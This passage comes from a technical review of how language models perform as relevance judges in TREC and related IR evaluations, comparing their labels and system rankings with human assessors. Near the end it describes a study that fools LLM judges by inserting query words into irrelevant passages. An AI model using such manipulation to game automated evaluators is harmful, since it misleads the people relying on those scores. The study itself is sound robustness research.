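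Counting wins also sets no minimum standard. A passage that an assessor would reject can still beat several worse ones and enter the ideal ranking, whereas UMBRELA can give every passage in the group a 0.

Arabzadeh and Clarke propose, but haven't tested, a combination of the two formats. UMBRELA would label everything, and a person would check the labels that conflict with the model's preferences.

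GPT-4o may have memorised some of the TREC labels used in these benchmarks. That could help some formats more than others, because a memorised grade is more useful to a judge that must output a grade than to one that must match nuggets. Each format is also represented by only one set of prompts, so a format could do worse because its prompts were poor.

### How much the wording matters

In a companion study, *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts from the same guidelines. The people all had at least a master's degree in computer science and had published in information retrieval. Each person and model wrote a yes/no prompt, a graded prompt and a pairwise prompt. Arabzadeh and Clarke dropped the writers whose prompts were unusable and ran the remaining 72 prompts,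 from 12 people and 12 models, on passages from the 2020 and 2021 tracks.

The table gives the average agreement with the assessors, followed by the standard deviation, calculated here from the published variances.

| Judge model | Prompt writers | Yes/no (kappa) | Graded (kappa) | Pairwise (share of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.02 or less |
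| GPT-4o | People | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.37 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Models | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | People | 0.17 ± 0.20 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | People | 0.24 ± 0.23 | 0.00 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.27 |

In Arabzadeh and Clarke's results for prompts that people wrote, yes/no and pairwise judgments varied far more than graded ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that graded judgments are the most sensitive to wording. The pairwise spread of 0.37 around an average of 0.58 suggests that some prompts failed almost completely while others worked well. The low spread for graded prompts isn't always a good sign, since Mistral's graded labels agreed with the assessors about as often as chance would predict, whatever the prompt.

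The prompts that models wrote used less varied language than those people wrote, and led to more consistent labels. UMBRELA was among the best prompts for graded judgments with all three judges. The study tested GPT-4o on a sample of up to ten passages per grade for each query, so GPT-4o's kappas aren't comparable with those for whole pools.

On GPT-4o, the gap between people's and models' pairwise prompts is 27 percentage points, more than twice the gap between preferences and UMBRELA in the first test above. A different pairwise prompt could easily have changed the order of the formats.

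*JudgeSense* (2026) finds that graded tasks are the least stable. It tests 25 judges on 880 items from general judging tasks, not retrieval, with each item given in two wordings of the same request. It subtracts the effect of random variation by checking how often a judge agrees with itself on an identical prompt. But it measures the stability of individual grades, and a judge can change many of these between two prompts and still have the same kappa with the assessors.

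Wording can also change how strict a judge is without making it better at telling passages apart. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept the UMBRELA scale and output format fixed and varied only the surrounding text, from rude to extremely deferential. They tested eight recent models on 3,498 query-passage pairs from the 2019 and 2020 tracks, with three versions of the text at each of five politeness levels.

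Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern. With neutral wording, its grades averaged about half a grade above the assessors', and its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.43. Both extremes of tone made it grade more strictly, which raised its kappa by about 0.05. The gain would have been larger with stricter assessors, and kappa could have fallen with more lenient ones. The rude prompts also told the model not to explain itself, so they differed in more than tone.

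Politeness made little difference for most of the other models, but a single phrase could still lower agreement. One of the three most deferential prompts cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, although a politeness classifier rated all three the same. Across all the models and tones, average nDCG@10 changed by at most 0.011.

### The LLMJudge challenge

The LLMJudge challenge of 2024 let research groups choose their own methods for labelling a common set of passages. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 sets of labels from eight groups, including nine baseline sets from the organisers. *LLMJudge* (2024), the first report on the challenge, reported 39 sets from seven groups. The test set had 4,423 labelled query-passage pairs for 25 queries from the 2023 Deep Learning track. Language models wrote ten of the queries.

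Kappa was below 0.45 for every set of labels, both on the four-grade scale and with every binary split. The highest kappa was 0.29 on the four-grade scale and 0.43 with the usual split. Tau was much higher, from 0.83 to 0.95. The table shows a selection of entries.

| Method | Judge model | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, binary | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Bing prompt with labelled examples | GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
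| Direct, trained on 2019–2022 labels | Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Direct, trained on 2019–2021 labels | Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Four criteria | Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Several direct prompts | FLAN-T5-large | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Ten questions | FLAN-T5-large | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Ten key facts | FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The last three rows give the fairest comparison of formats, because one team produced them all with the same small model and trained the same type of classifier to turn the model's answers into grades. Direct prompts gave the most accurate labels, followed by questions, while key facts were barely better than chance on the four-grade scale. Questions ranked the systems about as well as direct prompts did. The test used only 25 queries and a model with under a billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how the formats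 would compare on GPT-4o or newer models.

The two entries with the highest tau made opposite errors. The assessors gave a 2 or 3 to 1,185 passages. The four-criteria method gave those grades to 2,645, while the model trained on the 2019 to 2021 labels gave them to 668.

In the organisers' baselines, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. With GPT-4, a simple prompt, a prompt asking for reasoning and the Bing prompt all had kappas between 0.21 and 0.23 on the four-grade scale. With GPT-3.5, the same three prompts had kappas between 0.08 and 0.13.

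Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Best in Tau@LLMJudge*, also tried a format that none of the other benchmarks includes. The model read a passage, wrote the query it would best answer, and then rated how similar that query was to the real one. For the real query "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?", the model wrote "toughness of lobsters" for one passage and "cooking lobster" for another, and rated them 3 and 2, as the assessors had. But over the full test set, this method tied for the lowest tau in the challenge. A short query can't cover everything in a passage, so it can easily leave out an answer that takes up one sentence of a longer text.

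### Asking for a rationale

In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge does better if it writes a short justification before its score. Their collection has 46 Portuguese queries and 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs from 0 to 2, and their rounded average is the reference label. The team ran three models in February 2026, including Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Brazilian Portuguese, and used the labels to rank 15 search systems.

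Besides nDCG@10, the table includes tau for mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends only on how high the first relevant document appears, and for precision at 10, which is the share of the top ten documents that are relevant.

| Judge model | Prompt | Average overrating | Tau, nDCG@10 | Tau, MRR | Tau, precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Simple | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
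| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rationale | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | Simple | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rationale | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | Simple | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | Rationale | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The rationale prompt gave steadier rankings, with a tau for nDCG@10 of 0.90 to 0.92 across the three models, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the simple prompt. It didn't reduce overrating, which rose for two of the models. DeepSeek with the simple prompt had the least overrating but also the lowest tau for nDCG@10.

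Fernandes and colleagues recommend the rationale prompt for ranking systems, but the evidence for it is modest. DeepSeek's improvement from 0.81 to 0.92 reflects a change in the order of about six of the 105 pairs of systems, and eight of the 15 systems are variants of BM25. In the LLMJudge challenge, when NIST's team asked Llama-3-8B for reasoning, binary kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.34 but tau fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

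A judge can also match the best of these rankings without generating text. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) labelled the same 812 pairs with Jev, a model that can only choose from a fixed set of options. Tau was 0.92 for nDCG@10 and 0.90 for MRR. Jev was also lenient, giving 35% of the documents a higher label than the reference and 10% a lower one.

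No judge in the original study reached a tau of 0.9 for precision at 10. The queries average only about 6.5 relevant documents, so one wrong label can noticeably change a system's score. A team that plans to report precision shouldn't rely on a judge validated only with nDCG.

### Human labels as the reference

All these benchmarks count a departure from the human labels as an error, but the results can depend heavily on who did the labeling. At the Brazilian court, at least one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2 on 18% of the pairs. For the query "rules of procedure", the court has one such document for itself and another for its training institute, and nothing told the auditors which one the searcher wanted. When Fernandes and colleagues ranked the systems by each auditor's labels alone, tau for nDCG@10 against the combined labels was 0.94 and 0.92 for two auditors but only 0.54 for the other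 two. Those two had skipped about a tenth of the pairs, which may explain part of the gap. Every model did better than these two auditors, even though the auditors' own grades were part of the combined labels.

One team in the LLMJudge challenge trained a classifier on GPT-4o's grades, which were closer to what the team expected than the official labels were, and a second classifier on the official labels. Tested against the official labels, the GPT-4o-trained classifier had a binary kappa of 0.26 and the other had 0.39. This gap is expected when the official labels are used for both training and testing, so the scores can't settle which classifier was better at recognising relevant passages.

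*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compares a model's relevance labels with the official ones in NanoBEIR, a group of small retrieval datasets. For each query, the model ran a tournament of pairwise comparisons and selected as many documents as the official labels mark relevant. Its selection differed from the official one for 264 queries with one to ten relevant documents. Three models from other companies then compared the two selections without knowing which was which. In the 222 cases with a clear majority, the majority chose the tournament's documents 78% of the time.

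Those models might favor the same kinds of documents as the tournament model, but two of the paper's authors also chose the tournament's documents in 78% of their 416 non-tied judgments. Both had an interest in the result. Official labels that cover so few documents per query can easily miss good ones, but TREC's pools are much deeper, so the tournament's advantage would probably be smaller there.

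## Evaluation campaigns with human and model judges side by side

Most of the benchmarks so far used collections whose labels were already public. TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation is a cleaner test, because NIST's assessors and language models judged the same new submissions. The organisers took the 2024 queries from Bing's logs only weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o could not have memorised relevance labels for them.

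### Four ways to label the 2024 results

The 2024 track had 301 queries and 77 retrieval runs from 19 teams. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* compares four ways of labelling the pooled top 20 results:

- **Fully manual:** assessors labelled the whole pool for 27 queries without any help.
- **Filtering:** UMBRELA, the direct-scoring judge, removed every passage it graded 0. Assessors labelled the rest for 29 queries without seeing its grades.
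- **Post-editing:** UMBRELA removed the same kind of passage, but assessors saw its grades for the others and could change them. This covered 30 queries.
- **Fully automatic:** UMBRELA labelled the pools for all 301 queries.

The table compares the ranking of runs under UMBRELA's labels with the ranking under each set of human labels, for the same queries. The run-level tau compares rankings based on each run's average score over all queries. The per-query tau compares the rankings for each query separately, and the table gives the average.

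| Human labels | nDCG@20, run level | nDCG@20, per query | nDCG@100, run level | nDCG@100, per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Filtering | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.922 | 0.783 |
| Post-editing | 0.867 | 0.718 | 0.943 | 0.829 |

The run-level figures are close to or above 0.9, so UMBRELA would have ranked the systems much as the assessors did. Its rankings on single queries were far less reliable. Agreement also fell with fewer queries, to an average run-level tau of 0.768 for nDCG@20 when the organisers drew random samples of nine fully manual queries. They consider about ten queries enough for a reasonable ranking, which seems optimistic.

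Filtering and post-editing each cut the number of passages assessors had to read by about 40%. The organisers found no sign that the remaining human work helped, since the rankings from these two methods were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's were. But each group of assessors had different queries, so comparing their rankings mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the queries. Comparing rankings also doesn't measure whether individual labels improved. Under both methods, assessors couldn't recover a relevant passage that UMBRELA had graded 0, because they never saw it.

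The higher per-query tau for post-editing doesn't show that those labels were better, either. Assessors who see a model's grade may keep it, which raises agreement with the model whether or not the grade is right.

### Where the assessors were stricter

For the fully manual queries, assessors gave a 0 to an average of 172 passages per query, compared with 108 for UMBRELA. UMBRELA gave each of the other three grades to more passages than the assessors did, especially the grade of 1. The assessors also often disagreed with UMBRELA's top grade. Of the passages that UMBRELA graded 3, they gave a 3 to 263 and a 2 to 384.

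Some of the gap comes from inferences that the model made and the assessor did not. For a query about the changes that Marius made in the Roman empire, one document lists clues that describe Marius without naming him, much like the goldfish passages that never name the fish. UMBRELA gave the document a 3 and the assessor gave it a 0. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a document on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor rejected it.

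The assessors also made some odd choices. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one assessor gave a 3 to a document about cancer among people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and the organisers agree with UMBRELA's score. They had no budget for a second assessor on the same queries, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between the assessors and UMBRELA would also have occurred between two people.

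### Nuggets and citations in 2024

For the written answers in the 2024 track, AutoNuggetizer's run-level tau against human evaluation was between 0.727 and 0.901 (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*). The value depended on how much of the reference evaluation people had done. Pradeep and colleagues found closer agreement when they automated only the matching and left the nugget lists to people. Writing a good list therefore seems harder to automate than checking an answer against it.

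Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of citations with those of NIST's assessors on 45 runs and 36 queries. To save money, each judgment covered one sentence of an answer and only the first passage it cited. On 22 queries, the assessors worked without help, and their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of 6,742 pairs. Kappa for these pairs, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.33. On the other 14 queries, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%.

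GPT-4o was more lenient here as well. Assessors working without help chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, which chose "partial support" much more often. Tau between the two rankings of runs was still above 0.79.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person recheck 537 disagreements from scratch. For the queries where assessors had worked without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages.

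The sample contained only disagreements, and a single person rechecked them, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than the assessors overall. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a long sentence or rating a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. A second model, LLaMA-3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than the person did, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.29. Models that agree may share the same tendencies, so using a second model to recheck labels is a poor substitute for using another person.

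### Labels that count sub-narratives

In 2025, the track replaced short queries with narratives of two or three sentences (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). One of the 105 narratives covers the societal impact of sports, including pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset change athletes and the popularity of sports. A single passage can hardly be relevant to all of that, so the organisers split each narrative into sub-narratives. GPT-4.1 nano drafted a list, the larger GPT-4.1 refined it, and people reviewed and edited the result. The sports narrative has nine sub-narratives, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports".

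The relevance label counts how many of them a passage covers:

| Label | Meaning on the assessors' scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | General information, nothing specific |
| 2 | Addresses one sub-narrative |
| 3 | Addresses two or three |
| 4 | Addresses four or more |

This is a nugget rubric that produces a single number. Its middle grades have clearer meanings than "somewhat unclear" or "partial", which should help because direct scoring is weakest in that part of the scale. Like other single labels, though, the number doesn't record which parts of the information need a passage covers.

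The prompt for the model judges contains the narrative, the list of sub-narratives, the passage and nearly the same five grades. The model should decide whether the passage explains each sub-narrative properly or only mentions it, count the proper explanations and output a score. It should also lower the grade by 1 if the passage has some information irrelevant to the narrative, and by 2 if it has a lot.

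The assessors' scale, as Upadhyay and colleagues report it, has no such deduction. If a passage explains two sub-narratives well and spends the rest on cookery, an assessor who follows the scale gives it a 3, while a model that follows the prompt gives it a 1. The deduction also makes the model's label harder to interpret. A 2 can mean that a focused passage covers one sub-narrative, or that a passage covers two or three with some extra material, or four with a lot of it.

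One of the organisers' own examples shows the conflict. A passage on sport and society has the label 2 because it covers one sub-narrative, but it ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service, which should lower the label to 1 under the prompt's rule.

### How the 2025 judges did

The organisers used several model judges together: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Human assessors chose 22 narratives to judge and had time for only the three highest-priority submissions from each group.

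Upadhyay and colleagues report strong agreement between the rankings of the 46 retrieval runs under human and model labels, but much more scatter on single narratives. The published nDCG@30 scores give a run-level tau of about 0.92, with 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs in a different order. The model labels produced lower scores than the human labels for 45 of the 46 runs, but this changed the order very little.

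The nugget results for the written answers followed the 2024 pattern. Rankings by the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports agreed least with human evaluation when models did everything. They agreed better when models built the nuggets from passages that people had labelled, and best when people also edited the nuggets and a model only matched them. However, automatic matching weakened the agreement between rankings by the share of sub-narratives covered.

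When matching nuggets, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors about full support in 2024, but GPT-4.1 was more lenient than them in 2025. Across 20 runs that both judged with the same edited nuggets, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 0.34 and the assessors gave 0.25. Because the direction of the errors changed, a team can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment measured on an older model.

### What the relevance judgment task measured

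The 2025 track also invited teams to submit relevance labels instead of search results. Five groups submitted 36 sets of labels, most of them produced by the organisers. The results list an "agreement fraction" for each set, and the best sets reached 0.30 to 0.34. The table shows a selection of the sets.

| Set of labels | Agreement fraction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, with sub-narratives, medium reasoning | 0.34 | 0.21 |
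| jcru-ansR | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| jcru-ansR-all | 0.32 | Not available |
| Organisers' ensemble | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1, with sub-narratives, second version | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The 0.34 is probably a measure of pairwise agreement, not the share of passages to which the model and the assessor gave the same label. Upadhyay and colleagues say that they evaluated "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements". They calculated kappa only for labels on the 0 to 4 scale, but they also give an agreement fraction for sets labelled on other scales, where labels can't be compared for an exact match.

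The numbers don't fit that reading either. If the fraction were the observed agreement in the formula for kappa, the formula would also give the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.21 - 0.19}{1 - 0.19} \approx 0.02$$

This is the result for GPT-4.1 in the last row. With five grades, chance agreement could be as low as 2% only if the model and the assessors used almost entirely different parts of the scale. That is hard to believe of a judge with one of the best kappas in the task.

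The fraction most likely compares pairs of passages for the same narrative, though Upadhyay and colleagues don't give a formula. On this reading, a pair counts as agreement if the assessor and the model both rate the same passage higher, and pairs with a tie on either side are counted separately. A fraction of 0.34 then wouldn't mean that the model was wrong about the other 66%, because many of those pairs could be ties, which are frequent with only five grades. The results don't list the share of ties, so the fraction is hard to interpret.

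The highest kappa was 0.21. UMBRELA with GPT-4o had reached 0.31 to 0.37 on the Deep Learning tracks, but those tracks use four relevance grades and short queries. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With the sub-narratives in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B had a kappa of 0.17 at low reasoning effort, 0.21 at medium and 0.12 at high.

### Why poor labels can give a good ranking

The organisers' ensemble had a kappa of 0.18, but its labels ranked the runs in nearly the same order as the human labels did. An invented example shows how agreement can be low while the ranking barely changes. Three systems each return ten passages, with no passage in common, and each system's score is the number of relevant passages. Judge 1 accepts every relevant passage and also half of the non-relevant ones from each system. Judge 2 makes only five mistakes, but in all five it accepts a non-relevant passage from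 system R.

| | Assessor | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| System Q | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| System R | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong labels, out of 30 | – | 9 | 5 |
| Kappa | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Tau | – | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Judge 2 has the better labels and the worse ranking, because all its errors favour the worst system.

Judge 1 keeps the order, but its leniency shrinks the gap between P and R from four passages to two, so a few random errors could now reverse them. Averaging over many queries makes a reversal less likely. Per-query figures lack that averaging, which is the main reason they were low in 2024.

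The two tasks in DRAGUN, another 2025 track, show how loosely kappa and tau are linked. In one, systems wrote questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article. In the other, they wrote a 250-word report to help that reader decide how much to trust the article. Assessors researched 30 articles on the open web and wrote a rubric of questions and short answers for each. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B apply the rubrics, with labelled examples in the prompt.

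| Task | Raw agreement | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 82.1% | 0.47 | 0.678 |
| Reports | 86.7% | 0.50 | 0.872 |

The kappas are almost the same, but the model's rankings were much closer to the assessors' for reports than for questions. This may be partly because assessors checked only one or two of a system's ten questions against each rubric question, and the rest got no credit. The model checked all ten, so it could credit a question that no assessor had checked.

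Zhang and colleagues point out that kappa can be unfairly low when one label dominates, so they also report AC1, which is meant to avoid this problem. It was 0.85 for reports. But it is too easy to get a high AC1 here, because about 86% of the human labels in the report task are "none" (the report doesn't address the rubric answer). A judge that always answered "none" would have an AC1 of roughly 0.86 but a kappa of 0.

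### The first results from 2026

The 2026 track relied on models even more. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official retrieval scores counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was 2 or higher. The choice of judge model is important with this cutoff. When the team compared judges on documents for the 2025 narratives, Ministral-3-14B graded 76% of the documents 2 or higher, and GPT-5.5 graded 49% that high.

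People still wrote some of the rubrics for judging answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven runs. For 25 narratives, the track had one nugget list written by assessors and another by AutoNuggetizer, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the answers to both. The table, which includes the run from Irankhah's team, gives the share of vital nuggets that the answers fully supported.

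| Run | Human-written list | Automatic list |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| sol-research-first | 0.684 | 0.649 |
| facets | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| Track median | 0.488 | 0.155 |

The same model did the matching in both columns, so the drop comes from the lists. The order of these runs hardly changes, and the only two that swap places did not differ significantly in score. However, a single score means little unless the reader knows which list was used. DMLabRAGMerge, for example, covers nearly half of the vital facts on one list and 8% on the other.

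The automatic lists may also favour long answers. Within a narrative, the Spearman correlation between an answer's length and the number of nuggets it covered averaged 0.72 under the automatic lists, compared with 0.42 under the rubrics that people wrote for 17 other narratives.

For those 17 narratives, assessors also compared whole answers side by side. They preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first on 13 of them, although owa-glm5 had covered slightly less of the rubric. Even a perfect nugget judge would therefore miss whatever made them choose owa-glm5. Zendel and colleagues found that owa-glm5's answers were shorter and easier to read, but neither difference predicted which answer people preferred on a given narrative. On the other 25 narratives, assessors leaned towards sol-research-first, though not significantly.

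Before the official results came out, the team ranked six of its runs with its own model judge. Tau between that ranking and the official coverage scores was only 0.33 to 0.60. This figure is rough because six runs make 15 pairs, but Zendel and colleagues take it as a reason to test judges more systematically. Farzi and others published a benchmark for this in 2026, Auto-Judge, which compares model judges across several tasks with cited answers.

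### Do retrieval scores predict the final answer?

Relevance labels measure the search results, but users of a RAG system read only the answer. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better search results lead to answers that cover more nuggets. It combined 15 retrieval setups with up to four systems that write answers. The two sets of topics came from the 2024 RAG track and NeuCLIR, a TREC task with long report requests and news in Chinese, Persian and Russian.

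The two main measures for the search results were nDCG, computed from the assessors' relevance labels, and α-nDCG, computed from nuggets. α-nDCG gives a document less credit for nuggets that higher-ranked documents already contain. For the RAG track, Llama-70B-Instruct both decided which documents contained which nuggets and wrote the answers, so those results are less independent than the NeuCLIR results.

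On individual NeuCLIR topics, α-nDCG correlated with the answer's nugget coverage at 0.26 to 0.56, depending on which system wrote the answer, while relevance-based nDCG correlated at −0.02 to 0.14. A search engine can fill its top 20 with relevant articles that all make the same point, but a long report needs to cover more than one. On the RAG track's shorter queries, the correlations were closer, at 0.32 to 0.44 for α-nDCG and 0.29 to 0.35 for relevance-based nDCG.

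The picture changes when each retrieval setup's scores are averaged over all topics:

| System that writes the answer | NeuCLIR: α-nDCG | NeuCLIR: relevance | RAG track: α-nDCG | RAG track: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
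| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.29 | 0.23 | – | – |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage measures are consistently better predictors than relevance measures. The single-topic results support this, but these averages mostly don't, since relevance measures did at least as well in five of the seven comparisons. With only 15 setups, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to differ significantly from zero, so the gap for Bullet List on NeuCLIR is between two weak correlations.

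The writing system made a larger difference. GPT-Researcher with one query runs only one search, so the quality of that search largely determines what it can cover. LangGraph reads what it has found, looks for gaps and searches again with new queries, and a score for the original query predicts little about its final coverage. LangGraph's best coverage on NeuCLIR, 0.574, came from BM25 with a reranker, one of the weaker retrieval setups. A much stronger setup that combined three search methods with the same reranker gave 0.490, the same as BM25 alone.

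## Experiments that alter the passage, the prompt or the judge

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors in TREC 2024, and GPT-5.1 was too lenient on passages from 2019. Comparing labels doesn't show why, because real passages differ in length, wording and content at once. In an experiment, researchers can vary one of these and see whether the label changes.

### How often small models overrate passages

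In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overrating, which means giving a passage a higher label than the assessor gave it. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt. The table shows the share of passages graded too high or too low.

| Judge model | 2019: too high | 2019: too low | 2020: too high | 2020: too low |
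|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | 67% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | 55% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | 45% | 7% |

Most of the errors were small. The models rarely gave a 3 to a passage that the assessors had graded 0, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2.

The imbalance arises partly because more than half of the 2019 passages have a grade of 0, and a judge can overrate those but can't underrate them. Average grades are a fairer measure, and they still show leniency. In 2019, the models' grades averaged between 0.46 (Qwen) and 0.74 (Gemma) above the assessors'.

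When the prompt asked only whether a passage was relevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages. They overrated less when Yu and colleagues asked for a grade and then split the grades into relevant and not relevant. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models may be better suited to coarse yes-or-no decisions, but for a team that needs yes-or-no labels from a small model, asking for grades first looks like the better choice.

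### High confidence in wrong labels

A model's confidence in a label is the probability it assigns to that label. When the four models correctly gave a passage a 2 or 3, each model's average confidence was between 0.90 and 0.99. When they gave one of those grades to a passage that the assessors had graded 0 or 1, it was between 0.87 and 0.99. The two averages differed by at most 0.04 for every model. With yes/no labels, every model's average confidence was above 0.95, whether its labels were right or wrong.

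This is a problem for G-Eval-style scoring because it weights each grade by the same probabilities. If a judge wrongly gives goldfish passage B a 2 with a probability of 0.87, the lowest average for these errors, and assigns the other 0.13 to the correct grade of 1, the weighted score is still 1.87. Sending only low-confidence labels to a person wouldn't catch many of the errors.

Weighted scores may still help break ties between passages with the same grade, as Wang and colleagues found with chatbot answers. Yu and colleagues report average confidence and didn't test weighted scores, so their results don't rule this out.

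### Swapping the order of two passages

Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the more relevant of two passages that the assessors had given different grades. The models judged each pair in both orders and could not declare a tie.

Swapping the order of the two passages flipped the model's choice for 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and year. When the model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Even when one passage had the query's highest grade and the other had a 0, the choice flipped for nearly a third of pairs. In about three-quarters of all flips, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

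Yu and colleagues count flips as a kind of overrating, because the model treats a worse passage as equal to a better one. But a flip can also occur because the model favors whichever passage is in a certain position, which has nothing to do with grades. Excluding flips also somewhat inflates the accuracy on the remaining pairs, because it removes many of the hard cases. Qwen had the highest accuracy on those pairs but also the most flips.

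Larger models seem less affected by the order of the passages. GPT-4o's results in the benchmark by Arabzadeh and Clarke imply that swapping the order changed its choice on at most 9% of the pairs with one best and one unacceptable passage. Asking twice, once in each order, doubles the number of calls, but for small models a changed answer is a much better warning of unreliability than the model's confidence.

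### Rewriting the passage

Yu and colleagues tested whether style and length affect the relevance label by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write active-voice, passive-voice, shorter and longer versions of passages. They then used Gemini to check whether each version kept the original meaning, and discarded those that didn't.

| Rewrite | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| Active or passive voice | Nearly the same effect for both, so no preference for either |
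| Shorter | Lower labels from all four models |
| Longer | Higher labels for passages that had scored low, sometimes lower labels for passages that had scored high |

The results for longer passages are weak evidence that length itself raises the grade. A passage the judge first graded 0 can only move up and one it graded 3 can only move down, so rewriting that changed labels at random would produce much the same pattern.

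The drop for shorter passages is more convincing because it was consistent. However, the same model wrote and checked the summaries, and it may have missed cases where a summary left out the detail that answered the query.

Shortening the passages doesn't necessarily change the ranking of systems. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues gave judges summaries of about 80 tokens (roughly 60 words) instead of the full passages. With GPT-4o and the UMBRELA prompt, Kendall's tau against the assessors' ranking for 2020 was 0.94, the same as in UMBRELA's original validation with full passages.

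### Query words without an answer

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, noticed that many passages wrongly judged relevant contained the query's words but nothing useful. Passages that GPT-4o wrongly judged relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it correctly judged relevant.

To test whether the query's words themselves caused the errors, the researchers inserted them into two kinds of passages that should get a 0: strings of 100 random English words, and real passages that both the assessor and the judge had already graded 0. They inserted either the whole query at a random point or each of its words at a separate random point. They tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, with three direct prompts each.

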